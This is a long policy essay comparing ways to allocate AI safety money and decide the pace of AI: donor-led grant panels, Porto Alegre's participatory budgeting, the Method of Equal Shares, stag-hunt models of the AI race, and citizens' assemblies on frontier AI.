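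Sharing opinions can also make reviewers more timid. Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two field experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research proposals and then saw other evaluators' scores. The evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In an ordinary panel, this would favour safe projects with no obvious faults. Separate budgets offer some protection, because a recommender who still believes in a project after hearing the objections can fund it.

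Separate budgets also mean that the S-process doesn't need its members to agree, so the low reliability of scientific panels is less of a problem here. Its meetings are most useful if someone knows a fact that would change the others' minds, such as that an applicant's main researcher has left. This is a reason to discuss only the applicants that recommenders value very differently, and to keep those discussions short. Recommenders already have both their initial and final numbers, so the fund could run the simulation on each set and see which grants the meetings changed. A few years later, it could ask independent experts whether the grants that recommenders added did more good than the ones they dropped would have.

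### Fairness when the donor chooses the panel

Tallinn has no obligation to give this money away and could decide every grant alone. The S-process instead gives other people a good deal of influence, and the fund publishes more than most donors do, including each track's contribution to every listed grant. Recommenders may also share their own numbers. But the fund doesn't routinely give its reasons for each grant, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

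Tallinn decides how much influence to lend each recommender, however, and in 2025 he lent it unevenly. The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, about 5 percent of the total, down from 12 percent in 2024. If all twelve people had directed equal sums and the synthetic mean had directed none, the three Fairness recommenders would have directed about $8.6 million. The round as a whole recommended much more than $1.8 million for applications on fairness, with $3.6 million for those that targeted fairness alone and $10.71 million for those that targeted both fairness and freedom.

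Tallinn may have had good reasons for this. The funder's value functions are meant to let him defer more to people whose arguments he finds convincing, and equal shares would have protected the influence of a recommender who did careless work. But including people with other priorities on the panel doesn't guarantee those priorities any money. A recommender who wants influence, this year or next, has to convince Tallinn. Someone who thinks Tallinn's whole view of AI risk is mistaken would find that hard, and he might not have invited them in the first place.

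Recommenders and applicants also come from a small circle. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was a Main Track recommender in the year MIRI received the third-largest recommendation on the published list. The conflict rule should have kept him from funding MIRI or joining the panel's discussion of it, and almost all the money came from another track. Even so, a rejected applicant might reasonably wonder whether recommenders can impartially judge the employer of someone they meet every few weeks. The fund could reduce this problem by choosing more recommenders from outside the field, but those recommenders would need more than nine minutes to understand each application.

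Dependence on a few fortunes is also a risk for the recipients. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for safety work just as those companies were looking for savings. If the companies' value keeps rising, the donors will have more to give away, but the stricter limits on AI that some of their grantees want could also cost them more.

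## Participatory budgeting: residents dividing city money

In participatory budgeting, the residents of a city discuss how to spend part of its money and then vote on it. It is the best-measured case of public discussion that controls a real budget. According to *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, 267 Brazilian municipalities tried it between 1989 and 2016. More than 5,000 others did not, so researchers can compare the two groups.

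### Porto Alegre's yearly cycle

The practice began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a southern Brazilian city of more than a million people, after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. Until then, neighbourhood leaders had often delivered votes to politicians in exchange for personal favours and promises of public works, as Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018) explain in *Porto Alegre*. The new government replaced these private deals with a public cycle, which by the mid-1990s worked roughly like this:

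- In March and April, residents of each of the city's 16 regions met in open assemblies. Officials reported what they had done about the previous year's plan, and residents elected delegates in proportion to turnout.
- Until June, neighbourhood meetings proposed works such as sewers, paving and health posts, and each region ranked its priorities.
- In June and July, a second round of assemblies elected two councillors from each region to a citywide budget council. Five forums on subjects such as transport and education also sent councillors.
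- From August to December, the council met weekly. It divided the investment money between regions and approved a plan that listed every project and its expected cost.

The plan was a public promise. The city's legislature passed a more general budget, and the law did not require the mayor to build what the plan listed.

Neighbourhoods in the same region often fought over whose street came first. The council therefore proposed that each region's delegates agree on criteria before looking at any proposals. Delegates could still guess which criteria would help their own street, but they had to defend the criteria as rules for everybody.

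The council used points to divide money between regions. Each region received grades for how badly it lacked a service, how many people lived there and how high its residents had ranked that service, and the council decided how much weight each grade carried. In 1997 the city had 20 kilometres of street paving to share out. The results for two very different regions were as follows.

| | Extremo Sul | Centro |
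|---|---|---|
| Streets that needed paving | 80.21% | 0.14% |
| Population | 20,647 | 293,193 |
| Points for need (weight 3) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Points for population (weight 2) | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Points for residents' priority (weight 3) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total points, out of 262 for all regions | 26 | 11 |
| Paving received | 1,985 metres | 840 metres |

The formula strongly favoured need, giving Extremo Sul about 34 times as much paving per resident as Centro. But it was also crude, and probably gave Centro paving that it couldn't use, since 0.14 percent of Centro's streets would come to 840 metres only if it had about 600 kilometres of streets.

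The process nearly failed at the start. In 1989 wages took about 96 percent of the city's budget, and the city completed none of the 42 kilometres of paving it had planned. At one meeting the next year, there were 25 officials and 16 residents. Attendance recovered once the city had raised more tax and begun building. It reached 8,000 people in 1992 and more than 20,000 a year by the end of the decade (Gonçalves 2013, *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*). Even 20,000 was only about 1.5 percent of the population.

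Participants were poorer than average. Abers and colleagues report that in 1998, 30.3 percent of participants earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11.4 percent of the city as a whole. The very poorest came less often, and the elected councillors tended to have more money and education than the average resident.

Between 1989 and 2002, the share of households with a sewer connection rose from 46 to 85 percent. The city was also collecting more tax and receiving more federal money in the early 1990s, so some of the increase would have happened without assemblies. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with other cities.

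### Health spending and infant deaths

Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas of Brazil, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. Participatory budgeting operated in 228 of them for at least one mayor's term. Gonçalves compared each area with itself over time, adjusting for the mayor's party, the size of the budget, nationwide changes and trends in each state. The study covered health and sanitation because dirty water kills infants and residents regularly ranked sanitation among their top priorities.

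| Comparison | Change in health and sanitation's share of the budget | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | +3.3 percentage points | −2 |
| Adopters and others with similar incomes | +2.0 points | −1 |
| Adopters and others with similar education | +1.9 points | −1 |
| Adopters only, using differences in timing | +1.2 points | −1 |

Total spending per person didn't change, so the money came from other uses, mainly housing and urban services, education and administration. Gonçalves found no sign that housing or schooling suffered. The shift was modest compared with the national trend, in which health and sanitation rose from 13 to 23 percent of municipal spending over the same period. The three smaller estimates for infant deaths are fairly weak statistically, because chance alone could produce results that large up to one time in ten.

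The extra spending can't easily explain the fall in deaths. By Gonçalves's estimates, each additional percentage point of spending devoted to health and sanitation is associated with about 0.05 fewer infant deaths per 1,000. An extra 3.3 points would account for about 0.17 fewer deaths per 1,000, less than a tenth of the estimated fall of 2. Perhaps the delegates who checked on projects made the spending more effective. The reduction in deaths associated with health and sanitation spending was about four times as large where residents helped set the budget. Alternatively, these areas may have been improving for reasons unrelated to the assemblies.

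*Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) studied the 253 municipalities with at least 100,000 people between 1989 and 2008. It matched cities that used participatory budgeting with others of similar population, wealth, politics and region. Adoption was associated with 6 percent more health and sanitation spending per person and 11 percent fewer infant deaths. Programmes less than four years old were not associated with a significant difference in spending. Cities that had kept their programmes for at least eight years spent 23 percent more than cities without participatory budgeting, and had 19 percent fewer infant deaths than cities in the first four years of a programme.

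Infant mortality also varied with the mayor's party. Touchton and Wampler estimated 29 infant deaths per 1,000 births in cities with neither participatory budgeting nor a Workers' Party mayor, 27 with only a Workers' Party mayor, 26 with only participatory budgeting, and 23 with both.

### Which cities chose to adopt it

Mayors decided whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and the places that adopted it were already richer, more urban and better educated than the rest in 1991. Matching removes much of that difference, and comparing adopters only with each other removes the effect of any lasting trait they share. Neither method can rule out that a mayor who opened the budget to residents would have built more clinics anyway. Gonçalves adjusted for the mayor's party, but mayors from the same party can differ widely in how much they care about poor districts.

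One of Touchton and Wampler's figures suggests that such differences remain. Cities with both participatory budgeting and a Workers' Party mayor spent an estimated 812 reais per person on health and sanitation, compared with 234 in cities that had a Workers' Party mayor but no participatory budgeting. Assemblies alone are unlikely to have more than tripled spending.

The results for older programmes are also hard to interpret because programmes don't survive at random. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* found that municipalities were more likely to continue participatory budgeting if they had larger budgets per person and invested more. Some of the apparent benefit of eight years' practice may therefore come from whatever allowed those cities to keep their programmes.

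An earlier study was less favourable. *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (Boulding and Wampler, 2010) found that, among Brazil's 220 largest cities, those with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education, but it found little evidence of better outcomes. Wampler worked on both studies, and the earlier one used data from 1991 to 2000, when most programmes were young. There is fairly good evidence that residents moved money towards their priorities, and encouraging but much weaker evidence that this saved lives.

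### Why Porto Alegre's process declined

The Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in the 2004 election. The next two mayors kept the assemblies but gave them less money and attention. By the end of 2004, the city had completed 82 percent of the 5,556 projects planned since 1994. By the end of 2016, it had completed only 42 percent of the 3,712 projects planned since 2005, as Abers and colleagues report. Large works for the 2014 football World Cup overshadowed the residents' projects. The city's 2013 budget included a federal loan of 403 million reais for the World Cup works, while that year's participatory plan came to 174 million. In 2017 a new mayor suspended the process for two years.

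The process already had weaknesses under the Workers' Party. It worked well for small projects that neighbours could agree on, but it had no good way to involve residents in long-term planning. When a major road was needed to connect several regions, participants decided that the city should borrow abroad so that the road wouldn't compete with their own projects for funds.

The number of programmes in Brazil peaked in 2004 and then fell under parties of both left and right. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* argues that fiscal rules were an important cause. A law passed in 2000 made municipalities control their deficits, and other rules required minimum spending on health and education. Cities cut investment, the part of the budget that residents could most easily influence. A legal minimum for safety research would similarly leave less of the AI budget open to public discussion.

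Attendance in Porto Alegre stayed fairly stable as the money shrank, so residents hadn't simply lost interest. But the process had always depended on the mayor's support, and later mayors could neglect it without abolishing it.

### How 51 percent can take the whole budget

Many newer programmes let residents vote directly on projects. The city funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) gives the standard objection to this rule. If 51 percent of residents approve one set of projects and 49 percent approve a completely different set, all of the majority's projects are considered first, and the minority gets nothing if they use up the budget. Porto Alegre's formula gave every region some points, but a rule like that protects only minorities who live near each other.

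The Method of Equal Shares protects minorities wherever they live. Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced it for participatory budgeting in 2021. The count has four steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, on paper.
2. For each project, find the smallest payment per supporter that would cover its cost. A supporter with less than that left pays everything they have, and the others make up the difference. Drop any project that its supporters can't afford.
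3. Fund the project with the smallest payment, and subtract the payments from its supporters' shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining project is affordable.

In symbols, the payment ρ for a project that costs c satisfies

Σ min(ρ, bⱼ) = c,

where bⱼ is the money that voter j has left and the sum covers the project's supporters.

Suppose 100 voters have $100,000 to spend, or $1,000 each. Sixty live in the north and approve three projects there. The other 40 live in the south and approve two.

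| Project | Cost | Supporters | Payment each | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern road | $40,000 | 60 | $667 | Funded | Not funded |
| Northern car park | $36,000 | 60 | $600 | Funded | Funded third |
| Northern playground | $24,000 | 60 | $400 | Funded | Funded second |
| Southern clinic | $28,000 | 40 | $700 | Not funded | Funded fourth |
| Southern drains | $12,000 | 40 | $300 | Not funded | Funded first |

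If the city funds the most popular projects first, all the money goes to the north. Under Equal Shares, the drains come first because they need the smallest payment from each supporter, and southerners have $700 each left after paying for them. The playground comes next and leaves northerners with $600 each, exactly enough for the car park but not enough for the road. Southerners spend their last $700 each on the clinic. The north gets 60 percent of the money, the same as its share of the voters.

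Which result is more efficient depends on how voters benefit. If a voter benefits equally from every funded project they approve, Equal Shares produces 200 units of benefit and the usual rule 180. If a project's benefit rises with its cost, the usual rule does better, because it gives the average voter $60,000 worth of projects they approve, compared with $52,000 under Equal Shares. Organisers can give expensive projects a better chance by running Equal Shares on the second assumption, as *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) does.

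In real votes, voters often finish with small sums that can't buy anything, and *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that the method nearly always needs an extra step to spend the remainder. Organisers can, for instance, repeat the count with larger and larger imaginary budgets until the winning projects use up most of the real one. Strict proportionality can also exclude a good project whose supporters' shares fall just short of its cost. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting voters exceed their shares by a limited amount, and reports that this performed very well on data from real votes.

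### Wieliczka and Aarau

In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use Equal Shares, dividing 1 million złoty. The method greatly reduced the percentage of voters who had no influence on the result and kept projects in the southern part of the municipality from losing out, according to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*. That analysis is on a website that Peters maintains, so it isn't independent.

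Aarau, in Switzerland, followed in June with 50,000 francs. Each voter spread 10 points over at least three projects, and the method funded 17 of the 33 on the ballot, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. The usual rule would have funded seven. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) found that Aarau's winning projects represented more parts of the city and a wider range of preferences. The winning projects cost less than 3,000 francs each on average.

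Computer scientists have tested Equal Shares on many more votes by recounting old ballots. In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues found that it would have produced considerably fairer results than the usual rule. But recounts can't show how people would have behaved under the new method. Aarau told residents in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, which probably affected what they proposed. Phragmén's sequential rule is another fair option. In *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting*, Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis (2026) showed that the two methods are about equally proportional by one numerical measure, although Equal Shares offers stronger formal guarantees.

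### What would work for AI budgets

Porto Alegre's practice of starting each year with a report on the previous year would be easy to copy. OpenAI would have found it harder to neglect its 2023 promise of compute for safety research if outsiders had asked at an annual meeting how much the safety team had received. A joint fund could also borrow the practice of agreeing on criteria before anyone reads the proposals.

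Equal Shares would suit a public AI fund whose voters disagree about what matters. It resembles the S-process, which gives each recommender a separate budget, except that no donor sets the size of each budget. It also favors projects with broad support. In the earlier example, a $20,000 safety project that all 100 voters approved would cost them only $200 each and would be chosen first.

However, the method counts only support. Forty voters could pool their $40,000 for a project that the other 60 thought might kill them, and the 60 would have no way to object. This is rarely a problem for city projects such as drains, but an AI fund would need a separate safety check before any project reached the ballot. Equal shares would also be a poor way to decide whether a lab may train a dangerous model.

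Residents also know much more about their streets than about AI safety. They can see whether a sewer works, and they bear the consequences if it doesn't. The benefits of safety research are uncertain, may take years to appear and are spread across the world. Gonçalves suggests that residents may have favoured visible works because these made it easy to monitor the government. If so, voters dividing an AI budget might prefer a chatbot for the local clinic to research on deceptive models. There would also be no measure like infant mortality to show later whether they had chosen well.

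Delay would do far more harm with AI than with paving, because a fast-growing lab could nearly triple its compute in the nine months between the first assemblies and the final plan. Porto Alegre's mayor also had public money to share, whereas most frontier compute belongs to companies. Residents could divide a government fund or a donation, but they would need a new law or the company's consent to divide a lab's chips.

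Open meetings about AI might also attract an unrepresentative mix of people. A meeting about sewers draws the neighbours who lack them, but one about AI could easily fill with lab employees, investors and committed campaigners, while most of the people who share the risk stay at home. Choosing participants by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, would make that less likely.

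## Citizens' assemblies on the pace and purpose of AI

A citizens' assembly usually has between 20 and 200 members, who meet for at least five or six days over three to six months, according to DemNext's *Impact Report 2025*. Organisers pay the members, bring in professional facilitators and invite a range of experts to give evidence. Most assemblies have covered a single town, region or country. Some supporters now want a worldwide assembly to help decide how fast companies develop AI and what they develop it for.

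### An assembly independent of labs and governments

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have promoted citizens' assemblies on AI for several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for them long before the heads of the AI labs talked about slowing down. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposed an assembly as a way out of the AI race.

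Amodei had just called for slower improvement in AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway, because labs compete inside a larger contest between the American and Chinese governments. American labs and officials argue that China will win if they accept binding rules, so the labs can use that contest as an excuse to keep racing.

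The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of labs and national governments. It would set the pace of frontier AI and act as a witness that every side could believe. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to each country's population, about 18 would live in India, 17 in China and 4 in the United States. This would be fair to the people who share the risk, but an American president might not trust a body with four American members, and the Chinese government might distrust members it hadn't chosen.

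Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Evaluators could then see whether a lab was keeping to its promised pace. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang doubt that a favourable report would reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

Some evaluators share part of this concern. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that labs neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that payment never depend on the findings. A lab could meet those conditions and still choose its own thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate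 themselves. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) points out that nobody supervises the labs' body, whereas the brokers' organisation is supervised by a government agency.

### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare the race to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag but will settle for the hare if he expects someone else to leave. In their comparison, the stag is a period of pacing long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a lab or country can gain by racing alone.

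Suppose two players, A and B, have the following payoffs, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the earlier race between two labs, going fast was better whatever the rival did. Here, each player does best by copying the other. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pacing pays when

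4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), so p ≥ 2/3.

If A has no idea what B will do and sets p at one half, racing is worth 2.5 and pacing 2. Two players who both prefer a shared slowdown can therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

More players make this harder. Suppose there are five labs, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown. Each lab then needs at least a 2/3 chance that the other four will all pace. If their choices are independent, each of the four has to be about 90 percent likely to pace.

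Competition between countries adds to the problem. An American lab might think there is a 90 percent chance that all its domestic rivals will pace and a 70 percent chance that China will. If the two are independent, the chance that everyone paces is 63 percent, which is just too low.

### Do the real payoffs fit?

Everything depends on whether a player would rather pace with its rival than race ahead of it. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong and 0 after a catastrophe, while a shared slowdown is safe and worth 4. A player who thinks racing carries a risk c of catastrophe values a lead at

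6 × (1 − c).

If c is 50 percent, the lead is worth 3, as in the table. If c is 10 percent, the lead is worth 5.4, and the player will race even if certain that its rival will pace. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust will not help. With these numbers, the race is a stag hunt only for players who put the risk above a third. With a smaller lead, worth 4.2, a risk of 5 percent would be enough to make it a stag hunt. So whether an assurance scheme can work depends on how much the players fear AI and how much they expect to gain from being first.

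The labs' statements are some evidence for the stag hunt, but a lab gives up nothing by making them. Even a lab that plans to race has a reason to promise to pace, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival paces. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is better evidence, because the company loses something by waiting.

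Repeating the game also strengthens Landemore and Tang's case. If the labs in the earlier race game play every year and value next year's payoff at 80 percent of this year's, the choice between always racing and staying careful until the other races is a stag hunt. Staying careful is then the better choice if the rival is at least 25 percent likely to do the same, provided the labs can see each other's choices.

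The American government's public position looks much more like the prisoner's dilemma. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He later said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). These remarks may be partly a bargaining position, but a rival government would be unwise to assume so.

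Austin reports that Trump also threatened frontier labs with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. If a lab expects a penalty of f for pacing, the trust it needs rises from 2/3 to (2 + f)/3. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 83 percent, and with a penalty above 1, no level of trust is enough to make pacing worthwhile. Later in September, the labs' leaders signed a voluntary accord with the White House that lets them meet regularly to set safety standards. This may reduce their fear of antitrust law, but Austin thinks the administration could still use that law against any coordination it dislikes.

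Ordinary Americans seem more willing than their government to slow AI development. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix. However, in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) describes polls as only a broad guide to how people would judge particular policies. A poll answer may not show whether the person would still want to slow down if China didn't. An assembly could ask its members that question and give them several days to think about it.

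### Could an assembly supply the trust?

Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is pacing, and then an evaluator reports that it is. For A's confidence to reach 2/3, such a report has to be at least twice as likely when B is pacing as when B is secretly racing. In general, the report has to be at least

2(1 − p)/p

times as likely, where p is A's confidence beforehand. If A starts at 20 percent, the ratio has to be 8. An evaluator who always approves has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing, however often it reports.

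This supports Landemore and Tang's complaint about evaluators who depend on the labs. But it also limits what an assembly can contribute, because 100 people chosen by lot would have to rely on evaluators to learn what a data centre is running. Their discussion couldn't make up for a weak inspection. The assembly could help by choosing better evaluators, setting the thresholds and demanding access.

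Rivals could also arrange inspections without involving citizens. Arms-control treaties have relied on inspectors from the rival countries or from an international agency. An American government might well trust its own inspectors in a Chinese data centre more than an assembly. The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover Chinese labs, and an assembly would have no power to make those labs accept inspectors.

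An assembly might still help because it works in public. In a stag hunt, A has to believe that B will pace, and B's choice depends on whether B believes that A will. A private report to A doesn't settle B's doubts. If both governments accept the same public finding, and each knows that the other accepts it, they have a better reason to keep pacing. This would require an assembly that both governments regarded as honest, and none exists yet.

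### Landemore's three-tier plan

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had published a broader plan for deciding what AI is for. Landemore would prefer to hold assemblies in as many countries as possible and finish with a global one, but doubts that there is time. The plan therefore has three tiers, which run at different speeds:

1. AI models would interview a very large number of people and produce a draft within months. They would ask what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it.
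2. People would discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI facilitators. They would correct the draft and add their own reasons.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet in person and online, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly would then ratify, change or replace the earlier drafts.

The plan would use ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI because they already reach so many people. OpenAI said ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and the other two had roughly as many. The plan would produce a kind of global constitution for AI, or at least a first draft if time ran out.

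Landemore admits several weaknesses, including that the people who answered might not represent the world. Even a billion users are only about 12 percent of the world's population. If 70 percent of them wanted faster development but only 40 percent of everyone else did, the consultation would show a large majority in favour when only about 44 percent of people worldwide were. More answers from the same kinds of people wouldn't correct this.

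The models could also distort the answers they summarise. Landemore notes that The Economist compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values. Some models were more secular or individualist than any human society. Using several models to check one another could leave a record of where they disagreed, but a few labs would still control them all. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

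Reliance on the labs is also hard to reconcile with the September proposal, which requires an assembly independent of them. A lab that designs the interview, runs the model and stores the answers has more influence over the result than one that only pays an evaluator. The slower tiers could correct the lab's mistakes, but only if somebody funds those tiers after the labs have obtained a popular draft. Landemore wants governments to provide money and official standing, and the United Nations to convene the last assembly, so that the companies don't control the process.

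### What public deliberations on AI have done so far

Labs have already tried parts of this plan. Their projects were mostly consultations or experiments, and some involved no discussion between participants.

| Project | Who took part | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | 10 teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Teams built prototypes for collecting public views |
| Meta's first Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small online groups discussed bullying in virtual reality |
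| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Participants from several countries discussed chatbots |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | The public supplied principles for training a model |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | An AI interviewer asked each person about their use of AI and hopes for it |
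| Engaged California, 2026 | Open to every resident | Residents gave their views on a state platform |
| UK National Citizens' Assembly on AI, 2026 | Members of the public | The assembly followed forecasting exercises by experts |

OpenAI's programme produced methods for consulting the public, but Landemore, who advised it, says OpenAI never used them at anything close to the scale its reach would allow. Meta's forums covered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) describes reports that year about Meta's internal guidelines as a reminder that small groups still often set the rules for AI behind closed doors. Siu is associate director of the Stanford laboratory that helped run Meta's first forum, so the criticism does not come from hostility to the project.

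Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, produced the clearest measured result. They trained a model on principles they had collected from the public, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. This shows that lay people can contribute usefully to a technical product. However, the experiment had little visible effect on Anthropic's later practice. The company published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and some outside experts.

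Engaged California began as a pilot after the Los Angeles fires, when thousands of people helped produce 19 recommendations for the recovery. The state opened it to all residents in May 2026 for a discussion of AI, and the governor announced the results in October. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The state says the results will help guide its policies, but it is too early to tell whether they have changed any.

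In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels considers Engaged California a working example of Landemore's second tier. Residents decide whether to join Engaged California, unlike a citizens' assembly, so people with strong views about data centres or jobs were probably more likely to take part.

The British assembly, organised by the Odyssean Institute, has a more elaborate method. It started in February 2026 with exercises in which experts considered how AI risks might develop. The public was then supposed to deliberate on the experts' findings, and the process was due to end in November. No recommendations seem to be public yet.

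Local assemblies have produced more concrete advice. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends to consider how the county government should use AI. They approved 35 of the more than 50 recommendations proposed, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, whose 40 members agreed on 20 proposals. An earlier British group, the People's Panel on AI, asked for a global governing body and asked to continue as a panel, according to Connected by Data (2024).

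There are many smaller projects, and Connected by Data (2026) has collected more than 80 examples of public participation in AI. Worldwide deliberation is at a much earlier stage. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a plan for a permanent global assembly to begin discussing AI in early 2026. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still working out how to design community assemblies. *Lessons from the Democratic Odyssey* (2026) found few cross-border assemblies and none with a permanent institutional role.

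None of these deliberations appears to have controlled a budget. OpenAI chose which teams to fund, and Snohomish County's residents gave advice. The projects show that people can discuss AI and agree on recommendations, but they offer almost no evidence about how an assembly would divide money or compute. Porto Alegre's residents knew that a vote for one road could mean going without another, but an assembly doesn't face that choice if it can recommend everything it likes.

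### Dividing the work between citizens and specialists

An assembly that takes three to six months would struggle to keep up with a lab whose compute can double in six months. Kornbluh also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned in November of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right, an assembly could finish too late, since nobody has convened one yet.

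One reply is to have citizens decide the rules before an emergency and leave specialists to apply them. The work could be divided like this:

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Say what AI should be for and how much risk is acceptable | Citizens' assembly | In advance |
| Work out what went wrong in an incident | Technical specialists | Immediately |
| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within limits the assembly has set | Immediately |
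| Judge whether officials respected those limits | Citizens' assembly | Afterwards |

Citizens' assemblies on the pace and purpose of AI put to citizens the questions on which specialists have no special authority. Altman recently said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. As Austin notes, nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many bad things are acceptable, or who should suffer them. An assembly would be a much better place than a company to settle that.

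A citizens' assembly could also decide how much service customers should give up for a lower chance of catastrophe, which Gan's compute model leaves open. Members could see the estimated risk at several levels of lost service and choose one of those levels.

However, questions of value can easily be treated as technical ones. Suppose an assembly decides that a lab must stop if its monthly risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent, and five specialists then estimate the risk at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 2 and 6 percent. The lab can continue if the estimates are combined by taking the median, 0.8 percent, but must stop if they are combined by taking the mean, 1.9 percent. Choosing between the median and the mean looks technical, but it determines how much weight the most worried specialist's estimate gets. The assembly would need to choose that rule as well, before anyone knew which lab it would affect.

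Members would need some technical knowledge even for this limited role, because they couldn't sensibly set a risk limit without understanding how unreliable the estimates are. *AI and democratic publics* summarises the case made by supporters of assemblies, that a diverse group can learn from experts and combine what its members know. It also describes such groups as "lossy representations" of the public, meaning that they lose some detail. The loss can be large in a small assembly. If the public is evenly divided, a random group of 40 will split 60 to 40 percent or more unevenly about 27 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent of the time for a group of 200.

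Organisers should invite specialists who disagree and ask them what evidence would change their minds, because a bigger assembly doesn't protect against mistakes in evidence that all its members share.

### Secrecy and capture by organisers

Labs won't want to show randomly chosen citizens how their best models work, and sometimes they will have good reasons. For example, details of how a model helped someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous if they leaked. If specialists examine the secret material and the assembly sets only general limits, most of the secrets can stay inside the lab. But members then have to trust the specialists' conclusions, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. An assembly that could choose specialists from several organisations and replace them would depend less on the labs' goodwill.

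Drawing members by lot offers some protection against lobbying. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, told the podcast Denizen that assembly members don't have to raise campaign money or think about re-election. A company also can't know in advance which citizens to win over, but it can try to influence the organisers, who write the question, choose the experts and prepare the briefing papers. Asking how to share the benefits of faster AI, for example, would lead to a different discussion from asking whether AI should go faster.

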